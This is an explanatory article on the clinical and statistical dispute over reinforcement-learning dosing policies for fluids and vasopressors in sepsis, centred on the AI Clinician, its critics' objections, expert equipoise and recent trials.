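# The clinician dispute over reinforcement-learning policies for sepsis treatment

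## Sepsis treatment and how a computer learns a dosing policy

In sepsis, the body's dysregulated response to an infection stops organs from working properly. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. They have to decide repeatedly, for hours or days, how much of each to give. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to compute those decisions with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of choices whose result appears only later. The program uses the hospital records of past patients to produce a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and several American institutions published in 2018.

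The system's developers estimated that it would keep more patients alive than the treating doctors had. Other clinicians and statisticians objected, and the dispute soon extended beyond this system. Doctors disagree about the right dose for a given patient, and they can hardly predict the outcome of a whole sequence of doses. Hospital records contain outcomes, but sicker patients get more treatment, so high doses can be associated with deaths without causing them. It is therefore hard to know what would count as evidence that a dosing policy is good.

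### What fluids and vasopressors do

Each year there are about 49 million cases of sepsis and 13 million deaths from it, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline. Sepsis makes blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure drops and organs get too little blood. Clinicians track this with the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure in the arteries, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Some organs, such as the brain and kidneys, can keep their blood flow steady over a range of pressures, but below a MAP of about 60 mmHg they lose this ability and their blood flow falls with the pressure.

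Septic shock is the most severe form of sepsis. The patient needs vasopressors to maintain blood pressure even after adequate fluids, and the blood contains more than 2 mmol/L of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues are in distress. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, put hospital mortality in septic shock at over 40 per cent.

Fluids fill the vessels, so more blood returns to the heart and the heart pumps more out, but the effect can be brief. Nunes, Ladeira and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of hemodynamic effects of crystalloids in patients with circulatory shock*, measured it in 20 patients, 14 of them with septic shock, who each received 500 mL of a salt solution over half an hour. Average MAP rose from 74 to 82 mmHg by the end of the infusion and fell to 78 an hour later. The heart's output rose by 18 per cent and lost most of that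 gain in the same hour. Much of the solution leaves the vessels for the surrounding tissue; in theory only about a fifth stays in them. All 20 patients had already spent at least six hours on vasopressors, and Nunes and colleagues leave open whether fluid works for longer at the start of treatment. Still, the rise in MAP is similar to that in a systematic review summarised in *Personalised fluid resuscitation in the ICU*, where a fluid bolus raised MAP by 7.8 mmHg on average and MAP was close to its original level after an hour.

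Norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, acts much faster. According to Pfizer's prescribing information, *norepinephrine bitartrate injection, USP*, blood pressure settles at its new level within 5 minutes of the start of an infusion, and the effect stops within one or two minutes of switching it off. Nurses can therefore adjust the dose minute by minute while watching the monitor. Like fluids, the drug also increases the flow of blood back to the heart, because it tightens the veins where blood has pooled. A patient who receives norepinephrine early may need less fluid, which is one reason the two doses should be judged together.

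Too little of both treatments leaves organs short of blood. Excess fluid collects in the tissues, and Prescott and colleagues place most fluid-related harm above 50 mL per kilogram of body weight, or 3.5 litres for a 70 kg person. They also cite an observational study of 612 American hospitals in which patients who received around 4 litres died less often than those who received around 1.6 or 6.1 litres. This comparison shares a weakness with all such records, because doctors chose the volumes partly by how ill the patient looked. Vasopressors reduce blood flow to the abdominal organs and muscles, and they can disturb the heart's rhythm. In a randomised trial that compared a MAP target of 80–85 mmHg with one of 65–70 mmHg, the higher target caused more atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and did not reduce deaths.

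The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest first giving patients whose organs are short of blood at least 30 mL/kg of salt solution within three hours, then adding vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. The initial MAP target is 65 mmHg, or 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 and over. After these first steps, the guidelines leave many decisions to individual doctors, who make them differently.

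### One patient, three intervals

A hypothetical patient can illustrate the terms of reinforcement learning. She is 58, weighs 70 kg, and enters intensive care with pneumonia and falling blood pressure. The record of her stay is split into four-hour intervals.

| Hours | State | Fluids | Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | MAP 58, heart rate 118, lactate 3.8 | 2,100 mL | none | fluid level 5, vasopressor level 1 |
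| 4–8 | MAP 61, heart rate 112, lactate 3.1 | 400 mL | 0.10 | fluid level 4, vasopressor level 3 |
| 8–12 | MAP 68, heart rate 98, lactate 2.2 | 120 mL | 0.05 | fluid level 3, vasopressor level 2 |

A *state* is the summary of her measurements in one interval. This example shows only three of several dozen measurements. An *action* is the pair of doses she receives in that interval, each rounded to one of five levels, where level 1 means none and level 5 covers the largest doses. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions, ending in an outcome. Hers would continue past the third row, since the AI Clinician's records cover up to 72 hours, or 18 intervals.

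The *reward* is a number the researchers assign to what happens. In the AI Clinician, the only reward comes at the end, and it is plus 100 if she is alive 90 days later and minus 100 if she is dead. The rise in her MAP from 58 to 68 adds no reward by itself.

The *clinician policy* is the pattern of treatment in the records, which includes what her doctors did and what other doctors did for other patients. Reinforcement learning computes a *learned policy* from those records, and it may differ from the clinician policy. For hours 4–8, it might recommend fluid level 2 and vasopressor level 4, which means much less fluid and more than twice the norepinephrine than she received. Her record shows only how she fared after the doses she received. A computer can estimate how she would have fared after the recommended doses only from other patients who were in a similar state and received them.

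### How the AI Clinician computes its doses

*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) proposed a learned policy for sepsis a year before the AI Clinician. Two of the paper's five authors went on to build that better-known system.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained that system on four fifths of 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. For every four-hour interval, they extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and earlier illnesses. A clustering algorithm then sorted similar intervals into 750 groups, and each group became one state. Five fluid dose levels combined with five vasopressor dose levels gave 25 possible actions.

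The researchers next counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. Suppose 40 past patients in the state in the second row received the action in that row, and 10 of them were in the state in the third row four hours later. The estimated probability of that transition is 0.25. Repeating the count for all states and actions produces a table of transition probabilities $T(s',s,a)$, the chance that a patient in state $s$ who receives action $a$ will next be in state $s'$. The researchers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the computer would choose only among treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.

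With the table in hand, the computer can work out the *value* of a policy $\pi$ in each state, meaning the reward a patient there can expect on average if $\pi$ chooses every dose from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s',s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching state $s'$. The reward is zero until the trajectory ends. The discount factor $\gamma$, which the researchers set at 0.99, reduces a reward by one per cent for each interval before it arrives. Without the discount, a state from which 80 per cent of patients survive has a value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60.

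The computer starts with a random policy and calculates its value in every state. It then changes the action in each state to the one with the highest value, and repeats these two steps until no change improves the policy. This procedure, called *policy iteration*, reliably finds the best policy for the table. Whether that policy is also best for patients depends on how well the table describes them.

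In the first detailed critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued that nobody had shown that the system learned optimal treatment. The developers replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They simulated 2.5 million patient trajectories, using the table to generate each next state and the clinician policy to choose each dose. In these simulations, 22.47 per cent of patients died, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data. This close match tests the table on the doses doctors usually gave. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the doctors in the training records had taken the recommended action. In the other 237 states the recommended action was rarer, so the match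 offers little reassurance about the table's predictions for it.

The AI Clinician divides time into four-hour blocks and considers only the patient's current state, and both choices matter for the rest of the dispute. Norepinephrine works within five minutes. Jeter and colleagues describe a case in which a patient's pressure plummets, the doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one block. The summary of that block then shows a normal MAP next to a dose of vasopressor, and the computer may learn that patients with normal pressure should have the drug. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is coarse and called it a first compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes. Because the model considers only the current state, a patient whose MAP has climbed to 61 and one whose MAP has just dropped to 61 will get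 the same recommendation if their other readings put them in the same group. Habli and colleagues warn that the system could therefore recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose.

The other feature is the reward, which depends only on survival, so the AI Clinician has no blood-pressure target. Jeter and colleagues regard this as a defect, because the immediate purpose of both treatments is to keep blood pressure up, and a system without that goal may never learn to use the drugs for it. The developers chose this design deliberately, citing trials in which treatments improved a short-term measurement but worsened survival. They argue that being alive at 90 days is what matters to patients. Both points are reasonable. Survival at 90 days is the right goal, but it gives very little information about whether one dose on the first night was too high.

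### What its makers claimed

In their 2018 article, Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals. This database had no 90-day follow-up, so they used death in hospital as the outcome instead. On the scale from minus 100 to plus 100, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The statistical method behind these estimates has drawn much of the later criticism. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. Patients had been on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent under the learned policy had it been followed. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The researchers concluded that the system could improve outcomes but would first need testing in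 clinical trials with real-time data.

Imperial's press release, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, made stronger claims than the journal article. It reported that the system "matched or was better than the human doctors' decision" 98 per cent of the time and made more reliable treatment decisions than doctors. The main text of the article does not give this percentage, and Wighton does not explain how one decision was judged better than another. The article's central estimate compares two policies, each averaged over thousands of patients. A reader of the release will instead picture a doctor and a computer choosing a dose for the same patient, with the computer almost never choosing worse, but nobody had observed such a comparison. Wighton also reported plans to try the system in British hospitals and to commercialise it.

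A few months later, in reply to the charge that such claims could endanger patients, Komorowski and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device", and said the tool might have learned some incorrect decisions. Their reply is consistent with the original article's call for trials, but hardly with the tone of the release.

### Who grades, and what receives the grade

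There is no list of correct sepsis doses to check a policy against, so evaluators have to rely on clinicians' judgement or the outcomes of past patients. They can use either to evaluate a single dose, a trajectory, or the whole policy.

| | Grade from clinicians | Grade from past outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One dose | Would a doctor give this patient 400 mL and 0.10 µg/kg/min in hours 4–8? | How did past patients in that state fare after that dose? |
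| One trajectory | Does the course of treatment look sound from beginning to end? | Was the patient alive at 90 days? |
| The whole policy | Do doctors find its recommendations acceptable across many patients? | How many patients would live if it chose every dose? |

These grades can differ. The hypothetical patient may die even if every doctor who reads her chart approves of each dose, and a policy that saves lives on average may still include a few recommendations that would kill a patient.

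In the first exchange over the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system, using different patients and one-hour intervals, and published one patient's chart. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg while the system recommended no treatment. A clinician would consider this a failure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the model was not theirs and that one patient's trajectory can't prove anything about a policy, because living systems always produce outliers.

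Yet the developers' own comparison of doses with deaths hid a different kind of error, because it used the average gap between the doses a patient received and the doses the system recommended. Komorowski and colleagues themselves pointed out that a patient who got a litre too much and later a litre too little would count as having been treated exactly as recommended, even though both doses were wrong by the system's own standard.

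A good grade in one cell of the table therefore does not imply a good grade in another. The dispute is about which of the six, if any, could show that a learned policy is good for patients.

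## Whether a dose can be called wrong when experts disagree

To judge a single dose, a doctor needs some idea of the right one, but doctors have not agreed on how much fluid or vasopressor patients with sepsis should get. In 2019, the developers of the AI Clinician defended the system by relying on this disagreement, which they called equipoise. Equipoise is real uncertainty among experts about which of two treatments is better. It can exist even when an individual doctor feels certain, as long as equally informed colleagues prefer the other treatment and the evidence does not settle the matter. Clinical trials depend on equipoise because doctors can fairly assign treatments at random only if nobody knows that one option is worse.

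By the fourth hour, the hypothetical 58-year-old has had 2,100 mL of fluid (30 mL/kg), and her MAP is still only about 60. One doctor would give her another half-litre, and a colleague would start norepinephrine instead. If both know the trials and have examined her with the same care, their disagreement reflects equipoise.

Doses also differ because of carelessness. Scheeren, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Current use of vasopressors in septic shock*, note that the average MAP in registries and major trials was 75 to 80, well above the 65 or so that most doctors say they aim for. They suggest that staff may have kept the pressure high as a safety cushion, or may not have lowered the dose when the pressure recovered. No expert would defend a dose that stayed high because someone forgot to lower it.

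Doses can also differ because the goals of care differ. A frail patient or their family may have decided with the doctors against aggressive treatment. A low dose then reflects the goal of treatment rather than a belief about which dose works best. Trial researchers usually exclude such patients, but a hospital's records can contain doses that differ for any of these reasons, and readers can't tell from the dose alone which reason applied.

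### What doctors and expert panels prefer

In 2016 and 2017, Scheeren and colleagues surveyed 839 physicians from 82 countries, most of them intensive care specialists. Nearly all of them, 97 per cent, use norepinephrine as their first vasopressor. Seventy per cent aim for a mean arterial pressure above 60–65 mmHg, 25 per cent for above 70–75, and 3 per cent for above 80–85. They differed most on when to start a vasopressor. Forty-four per cent first assess whether more fluid would still increase the heart's output, and 27 per cent wait until more fluid would no longer do so. Another 26 per cent start earlier, or without considering whether more fluid would help.

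Doctors with more than five years in intensive care gave the same answers as the rest, so inexperience does not explain the split. Scheeren and colleagues suggest that doctors may weigh the same evidence differently, or may agree about the evidence but adapt treatment to different patients, because septic shock varies so much. Only the first is equipoise, because doctors who had different patients in mind might agree about how to treat the same patient. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It is also limited because perhaps a tenth of the European intensive care society's members replied, and they may not have described their practice accurately.

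The same researchers put a shorter list of questions to 34 experts who had published on vasopressors. If at least 80 per cent agreed, the recommendation counted as strong, and if 70 to 80 per cent agreed, it counted as conditional. A MAP target of 65 passed the higher threshold. The advice to start vasopressors before fluid resuscitation is complete reached only the lower one, so at least seven of the 34 did not share it. In 2019, then, a learned policy that started norepinephrine early would have matched the advice of most experts and the habits of about a quarter of ordinary respondents. (Anthony Gordon, one of the AI Clinician's five developers, was a co-author of the survey.)

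Such thresholds are conventions for counting opinions, and a dose does not become harmful because one more expert opposes it. Experts can also agree strongly when the evidence is weak. In the same exercise, 29 of the 34 experts favoured steroids for low blood pressure that resists treatment, although no strong evidence showed that steroids save lives in that situation.

### What the trials have settled

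Since the 2019 exchange, four large trials have tested the main points of disagreement.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Deaths by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 trial (2020) | Aged 65 or over, with low pressure from widened blood vessels | MAP target of 60–65 v usual care | 41.0% v 43.8% |
| CLASSIC (2022) | Septic shock, in intensive care | Restricted v standard fluid | 42.3% v 42.1% |
| CLOVERS (2023) | Sepsis with low blood pressure | Restricted fluid and earlier vasopressors v liberal fluid | 14.0% v 14.9% (before going home) |
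| ARISE FLUIDS (2026) | Septic shock, in the emergency department | Restricted fluid and early vasopressors v more fluid and later vasopressors | 16.4% v 14.4% |

None of the differences in deaths is statistically significant. Medical Xpress' *No fewer deaths seen with restricted IV fluid for septic shock* (2022) also reports nearly equal rates of serious adverse events in CLASSIC, 29.4 per cent with restricted fluid and 30.8 per cent with standard treatment.

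Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) reported the ARISE FLUIDS trial in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, stating at the outset that equipoise still existed. At 51 sites in three countries, they enrolled 1,000 patients whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid. In one group, doctors stopped resuscitation fluids and started a vasopressor immediately. In the other, they first gave as much as another litre of fluid, then added a vasopressor if blood pressure stayed low. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was more common in the group given more fluid (5.0 against 0.6 per cent), but staff knew which treatment each patient had received, which may have influenced their reports.

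The two strategies differed less than their names suggest. Over 24 hours the median patient received 1.1 litres of fluid in the vasopressor group and 2.2 litres in the fluids group. Two thirds of the fluids group also received a vasopressor, typically starting an hour later than patients in the vasopressor group. The equipoise in this trial therefore covered a difference of about a litre of fluid and an hour's delay in starting a vasopressor.

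A neutral result does not prove that two treatments are equally good. The confidence interval in ARISE FLUIDS runs from 15 per cent fewer deaths with early vasopressors to 54 per cent more. An average can also hide opposite effects in different patients. In *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, Singer and Vincent (2026) argue that many treatments probably help some critically ill patients, harm others and make no difference to the rest, and that enrolling thousands more patients would not remove the problem. They cite death rates in the control groups of septic shock trials, which have ranged from 13.8 to 84.6 per cent, as a sign of how mixed these patients are. If they are right, a particular patient may have a best dose even where experts cannot say which strategy is better on average. Those who build learned policies hope to find such doses, but a neutral average cannot confirm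 that they have.

The evidence for the familiar blood pressure target of 65 is weaker than it may seem. *Association between different MAP levels and 30-day mortality in sepsis patients* gives the average MAP in the low-target group of the 65 trial as 66.7, above the target range of 60–65. In the French trial that compared targets of 65–70 and 80–85, the lower group averaged 75. A later Japanese trial, OPTPRESS, compared the same two targets in patients aged 65 and over, and its investigators stopped it early because more patients were dying in the higher group. Doctors in all three trials missed their targets by so much that Singer and Vincent doubt the results support any conclusion.

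Guideline panels differ in how confident they are in this evidence. The international panel recommends a target of 65 over higher targets and rates the certainty as moderate. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* of 2024 only suggest 65. The Japanese panel pooled three trials and estimated that higher targets led to 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 43 fewer to 24 more. Both panels compared 65 with higher targets, so neither comparison shows how far below 65 the pressure can safely fall.

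In the Society of Critical Care Medicine's 2026 guideline, the panel uses "recommend" for strong advice and "suggest" for weaker advice. It suggests, with low certainty, an initial 30 mL/kg of fluid and, with very low certainty, giving fluid before vasopressors, though doctors may start both at once in unstable shock. After the first 30 mL/kg, doctors may follow either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and on whether a monitored bed is available. So the hypothetical patient's 400 mL in hours 4–8 and the smaller volume that a learned policy might select could both fit the guideline.

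The guideline appeared in March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Guidelines released for management of sepsis in adults, children* (2026), three months before ARISE FLUIDS. A British trial, EVIS, is comparing norepinephrine on arrival in hospital with the usual fluid-first treatment. The registry history in DataLookout's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis* lists it as still recruiting and shows that the investigators have cut the target from 3,286 patients to about 1,000.

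### Vasopressors for patients with normal pressure

The critics and the developers had only part of this evidence in 2019. Jeter and colleagues argued that all evidence-based practice reserves vasopressors for patients with low blood pressure, which they defined as a MAP below 65. They said that giving the drugs to a patient with normal pressure would be "universally iatrogenic", meaning that everyone would regard it as harm caused by treatment. They also argued that nothing guaranteed the AI Clinician would avoid this, because it worked in four-hour blocks and had no reward for blood pressure. Concluding that the system is unsafe requires another premise, reconstructed here, that developers must rule out a grave error before anyone trusts a policy.

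Komorowski and colleagues replied that experts have not settled how much fluid to give, when to start vasopressors or which measurements to aim for. They wrote that practice varies greatly and that doctors also injure patients with wrong doses. They did not deny that the system might sometimes recommend vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure.

The critics' first premise is too strong if "universally" is taken literally. In hours 8–12 the hypothetical patient has a MAP of 68 but is still receiving norepinephrine, so her pressure may be normal only because of the drug. Doctors also differ on when to treat. In the European survey, 28 per cent aimed for a MAP above 70, so they would presumably treat a patient at 67. And 21 per cent said their main reason for increasing a vasopressor was signs of failing organs in a patient whose pressure had already reached its target.

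These objections do not refute the narrower claim that doctors should not start a vasopressor in a patient who has normal blood pressure without one and shows no sign of poor blood flow. The developers' appeal to equipoise does not apply here, because the doctors who disagree about timing are talking about patients whose pressure is low. ARISE FLUIDS enrolled only patients with a MAP below 65 or a systolic pressure (the peak pressure at each heartbeat) below 90. CLOVERS also enrolled patients with low pressure, and the one trial of early norepinephrine that Komorowski and colleagues cited studied patients in septic shock.

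The developers gave a physiological argument that a small dose of vasopressor can help restore the circulation with less fluid. They wrote that the system's strategy applies to sepsis of any severity, with or without shock. This is a reasonable hypothesis for a trial, but experts were not already evenly divided on it.

The critics' last premise concerns only what the system might do. The developers could have used their own data to work out how often it did so. The learned policy would have kept patients on vasopressors for much more of the time than their doctors did. The extra hours could have gone to patients with low blood pressure whose doctors were still giving fluid, or to patients with normal blood pressure. Neither side published that breakdown in the exchange, and without it nobody can tell whether the objection applies to rare cases or to a large part of the policy.

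### The two thirds who never had a vasopressor

Jeter and colleagues also argued that the developers had studied the wrong patients. Only about a third of the patients in each database received a vasopressor. The critics thought it safe to assume from this that only a third had seriously low blood pressure, and they concluded that the other two thirds did not need the system.

The middle step assumes that doctors gave vasopressors to every patient who needed them. The critics do not state this premise, so it is a reconstruction of their argument. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this assumption treats human doctors as the gold standard, when an algorithm might reveal useful treatments that doctors rarely try. The European survey supports them to some extent. If a doctor waits until fluid has done all it can before giving a vasopressor, a patient with low blood pressure may recover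 on several litres of fluid and have no vasopressor recorded. The critics' conclusion also overlooks fluid doses, which are half of what the AI Clinician recommends. A patient who needs no norepinephrine can still get too much fluid.

The critics still had a point about the mixture of patients. If many patients are stable and doing well without vasopressors, a policy can get credit for withholding the drugs from them, which matters when researchers estimate its value. Komorowski and colleagues replied that learning when to withhold a drug is among the hardest things in medicine. That is true of borderline cases, but less true when a patient was never close to needing the drug.

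Because the developers rejected doctors' decisions as the standard, they needed another reason to think that less fluid and more vasopressor would be better. They cited a small early CLASSIC trial, in which the outcomes that matter to patients all favoured restricted fluid, and the 2019 trial in which early norepinephrine brought shock under control more often. Larger trials have not confirmed these benefits. Death rates were almost identical with and without fluid restriction in the full CLASSIC trial, and ARISE FLUIDS found no benefit from combining less fluid with early vasopressors. These results don't refute the AI Clinician, because its supposed advantage lies in choosing the right patients for each dose, but they do remove the argument that trials were already starting to confirm its general preference for less fluid and more vasopressor.

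### One chart from a different model

The critique's most vivid evidence is the chart of a patient whom the critics' version of the system left untreated for hours at low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the original system, called the example "cherry-picked." The patient's own doctors had tolerated a MAP of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose. The developers found this decision very unusual, thought some external factor probably explained it, and suggested that the patient may not have belonged in the critics' training data.

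They did not say what the factor might have been. It could have been a decision to limit treatment or a faulty pressure reading. In either case the chart would be a poor test of a dosing rule, because a doctor cannot call the recommendation wrong without knowing what the treatment was meant to achieve. But the missing context does not explain why the model recommended nothing. If its input measurements contained no sign of a decision to limit care, its recommendation could not have been based on one.

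Brief drops in MAP below 65 are common even in treated patients. *Treatment and outcomes of vasodilatory shock in an academic medical center* (Nielsen, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,922 admissions in which patients had received vasopressors for at least six hours, drawn from MIMIC-III, the database that both sides used. The MAP stayed above 65 throughout in only 3 per cent of these admissions, and above 55 in only 16 per cent. A rule that counted every reading below 65 as a treatment error would therefore fault the care of nearly every patient in that study. The chart is worrying because the low pressure lasted for hours and the model recommended no treatment during that time.

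The chart came from a different model because Jeter and colleagues did not have the original code. They asked for it in October 2018 and, after months without receiving it, rebuilt the system from the published description. The developers, Komorowski and colleagues, say they put the code online in January 2019 and then notified everyone who had asked for it. Jeter and colleagues used 5,366 patients, less than a third of the number of admissions in the original Boston data. They included only patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, to ensure that all of them had needed treatment. These patients were much sicker, and 40 per cent of them died, nearly twice the share in the developers' data. The developers replied that this selection leaves out the decision whether to start a drug.

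The critics' one-hour intervals could also change what the model learns. If a patient receives a bolus within one hour and no more fluid afterwards, a four-hour block contains fluid, but three of the four one-hour blocks contain none, so "no fluid" becomes a much more common action in the data.

For these reasons, the chart shows only that a system built in a similar way, with survival as its only reward, can leave this patient untreated and still receive a high estimated value. It cannot show that the AI Clinician would have done the same. To rule this out for their own model, the developers would have had to count the intervals in which a patient's MAP was below 65 and the system recommended neither treatment, but their reply contains no such count.

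### Doses outside the disputed range

If practice is not the standard, clinicians can still object to a dose on other grounds, such as a treatment's failure in trials. The 2026 guideline recommends against starch solutions as resuscitation fluid and recommends norepinephrine over dopamine, an older vasopressor, both with high certainty. A doctor who rejects a starch infusion relies on evidence of harm, and would be right even if every hospital still used starch. Physiology provides weaker grounds, because improving a patient's measurements does not guarantee better survival.

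The developers also gave some weight to common practice. They presented the system's restriction to fairly common treatments as a safety feature, and they doubted the critics' chart because the doctors in it had behaved so unusually. In both arguments, a rare dose needs justification, but being common does not make a dose right. This is a sensible way to use practice, and it also entitles the critics to ask for evidence before a patient receives a dose when a policy departs from what nearly all doctors would do.

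Komorowski and colleagues accepted that such evidence would have to come from prospective testing. In 2018, Komorowski and his co-developer Aldo Faisal had already co-written a paper on how much evaluations from past records depend on a well-calibrated estimate of the clinician policy. In January 2019, they and a third developer, Leo Celi, helped write guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care.

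Equipoise covers only the doses over which experts are divided. Doctors who disagree about whether to give one litre or two can agree that ten would be dangerous. In ARISE FLUIDS, doctors could give fluids and vasopressors together to any patient whose pressure became critically low, whichever group the patient was in. No group in the four trials had a MAP target below 60. *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026) lists irreversible organ injury, circulatory collapse and death as possible consequences of critically low pressure. In *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*, an analysis of OPTPRESS patients, those who spent longer at low pressure were more likely to die. Sicker patients are harder to bring up to target, so this association overstates the effect of pressure alone. But uncertainty about whether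 to aim for 60, 65 or 75 does not justify leaving a patient at 50 for ten hours without a reason such as an agreed limit on treatment.

The end of the disputed range also depends on the patient. Peake and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors were already restricting their fluids, for example because of heart failure. Their finding that an extra litre made no difference on average therefore provides no evidence about such patients, for whom that litre may be plainly wrong.

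The combination of doses also matters. In the vasopressor group of ARISE FLUIDS, patients got little fluid because a drug was already supporting their blood pressure. In the fluids group, doctors could delay the drug because they were giving more fluid. A policy could combine the small volume from the first group with the late vasopressor from the second. Respectable experts would support each half of that recommendation, but a patient with low blood pressure would get neither treatment, which nobody in the trial had proposed.

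## Judging one dose and judging a course of treatment

Doses also add up over time. Suppose a 70 kg patient has slightly low blood pressure at every check, and a policy recommends 848 mL of fluid for each four-hour block. A rebuilt version of the AI Clinician recommended this volume for a single block, but repeating it all day is hypothetical. A doctor who sees only the current block may find 848 mL unremarkable, since the guideline suggests at least 2,100 mL for such a patient in the first three hours of treatment.

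| Hours | Fluid in this block | Running total | Total per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 848 mL | 848 mL | 12 mL |
| 4–8 | 848 mL | 1,696 mL | 24 mL |
| 8–12 | 848 mL | 2,544 mL | 36 mL |
| 12–16 | 848 mL | 3,392 mL | 48 mL |
| 16–20 | 848 mL | 4,240 mL | 61 mL |
| 20–24 | 848 mL | 5,088 mL | 73 mL |

Early in the fifth block the total passes 50 mL/kg, the level above which most fluid-related harm occurs, according to the international guideline panel. By the end of the day the patient has had about 5.1 litres. A doctor would want a strong reason for giving that much, but no single dose stands out as the mistake, because the fifth is the same as the first. The AI Clinician's inputs include fluid balance, so its recommended doses may fall as fluid accumulates. A doctor would have to look at the whole sequence to find out whether they do.

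### Why a sequence is hard to grade

A chart with running totals would solve that problem, but several groups of researchers have described others. Together, their observations support an argument that clinicians cannot grade a recommended sequence at all, though none of these researchers draws that conclusion.

A dose is hard to judge alone because its value depends on the doses before and after it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians work through four cases with a retrained AI Clinician. They argue that to find the best decision, a doctor must understand how earlier treatments led to the patient's present state and how later ones might change the outcome. The AI Clinician's estimate of a dose's value also depends on later doses, because it is calculated as if the policy chooses all of them. Suppose that after a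 half-litre of fluid, 85 per cent of patients survive if the fluid then stops, and 75 per cent if it continues. If survival scores 100 points and death minus 100, the half-litre is worth 70 points in the first case and 50 in the second, before discounting. A doctor who judges the dose assuming their own usual care will follow is therefore judging something different from what the AI Clinician estimated.

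The outcome that determines the AI Clinician's reward, survival at 90 days, also comes long after most dosing decisions. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that doctors often balance short-term and long-term goals poorly. Their example was a fluid bolus that improves blood pressure and urine output now but may impair the organs later. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that outcomes are hard to attribute to individual decisions over a long stay in intensive care. If a patient dies in the fifth week, a doctor can hardly tell which of 18 dosing decisions in the first three days contributed.

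Nobody sees what would have happened under the other course of treatment, either. According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of sepsis decisions, some treatments are better on average, but the person choosing may not be able to know this at the time.

Doctors seldom think in fixed doses per block. They traditionally set a target blood pressure and adjust treatment to reach it, as Habli and colleagues describe. The intensive care unit described in *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility* aims for a mean arterial pressure of 65–70 mmHg and lets the physician choose the dose within that range. If norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min cannot maintain the pressure, the unit adds a second drug. In the European survey by Scheeren and colleagues, most doctors judged their initial treatment by its effect on blood pressure, and only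 7 per cent by cardiac output.

Participants in the 2023 study found the computer's units strange. One of its fluid levels was 75 mL over four hours, and a clinician remarked, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." Four of the 24 said they would be uncomfortable committing to a riskier treatment for four hours. One of them described giving a bolus and checking its effect within an hour or two. A list of fixed doses doesn't include the rule such a doctor would have used to change them.

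### What doctors can still rule out

The argument also depends on the premise, again a reconstruction, that a grader must foresee the outcome before giving any grade. This is plausible when a doctor has to choose between two reasonable courses, but a doctor can reject a bad course with much less knowledge. Vasopressors act almost at once, as Jeter and colleagues stressed, so doctors know what should happen to blood pressure soon after a dose. They can object to a course that leaves a patient at a MAP of 50 for ten hours, or that continues a high dose long after the patient has recovered, without knowing whether the patient will be alive at day 90.

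The developers warn that a treatment can improve a measurement and still worsen survival. This limits the objection, because good blood pressure does not prove that a course of treatment was good. But the warning does little to justify a course with prolonged, very low pressure.

Doctors can also grade short sequences of treatment if the plan includes what to do when the patient fails to respond. In the 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, five intensive care physicians rated 88 possible treatments across six difficult cases, on a scale from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). Most options covered a single four-hour decision, but some were conditional, such as giving less than a litre of fluid, then starting a vasopressor if the fluid had no effect. The panel could rate these conditional plans, but the computer could not recommend them because its options allowed only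 a fixed treatment for each four-hour block.

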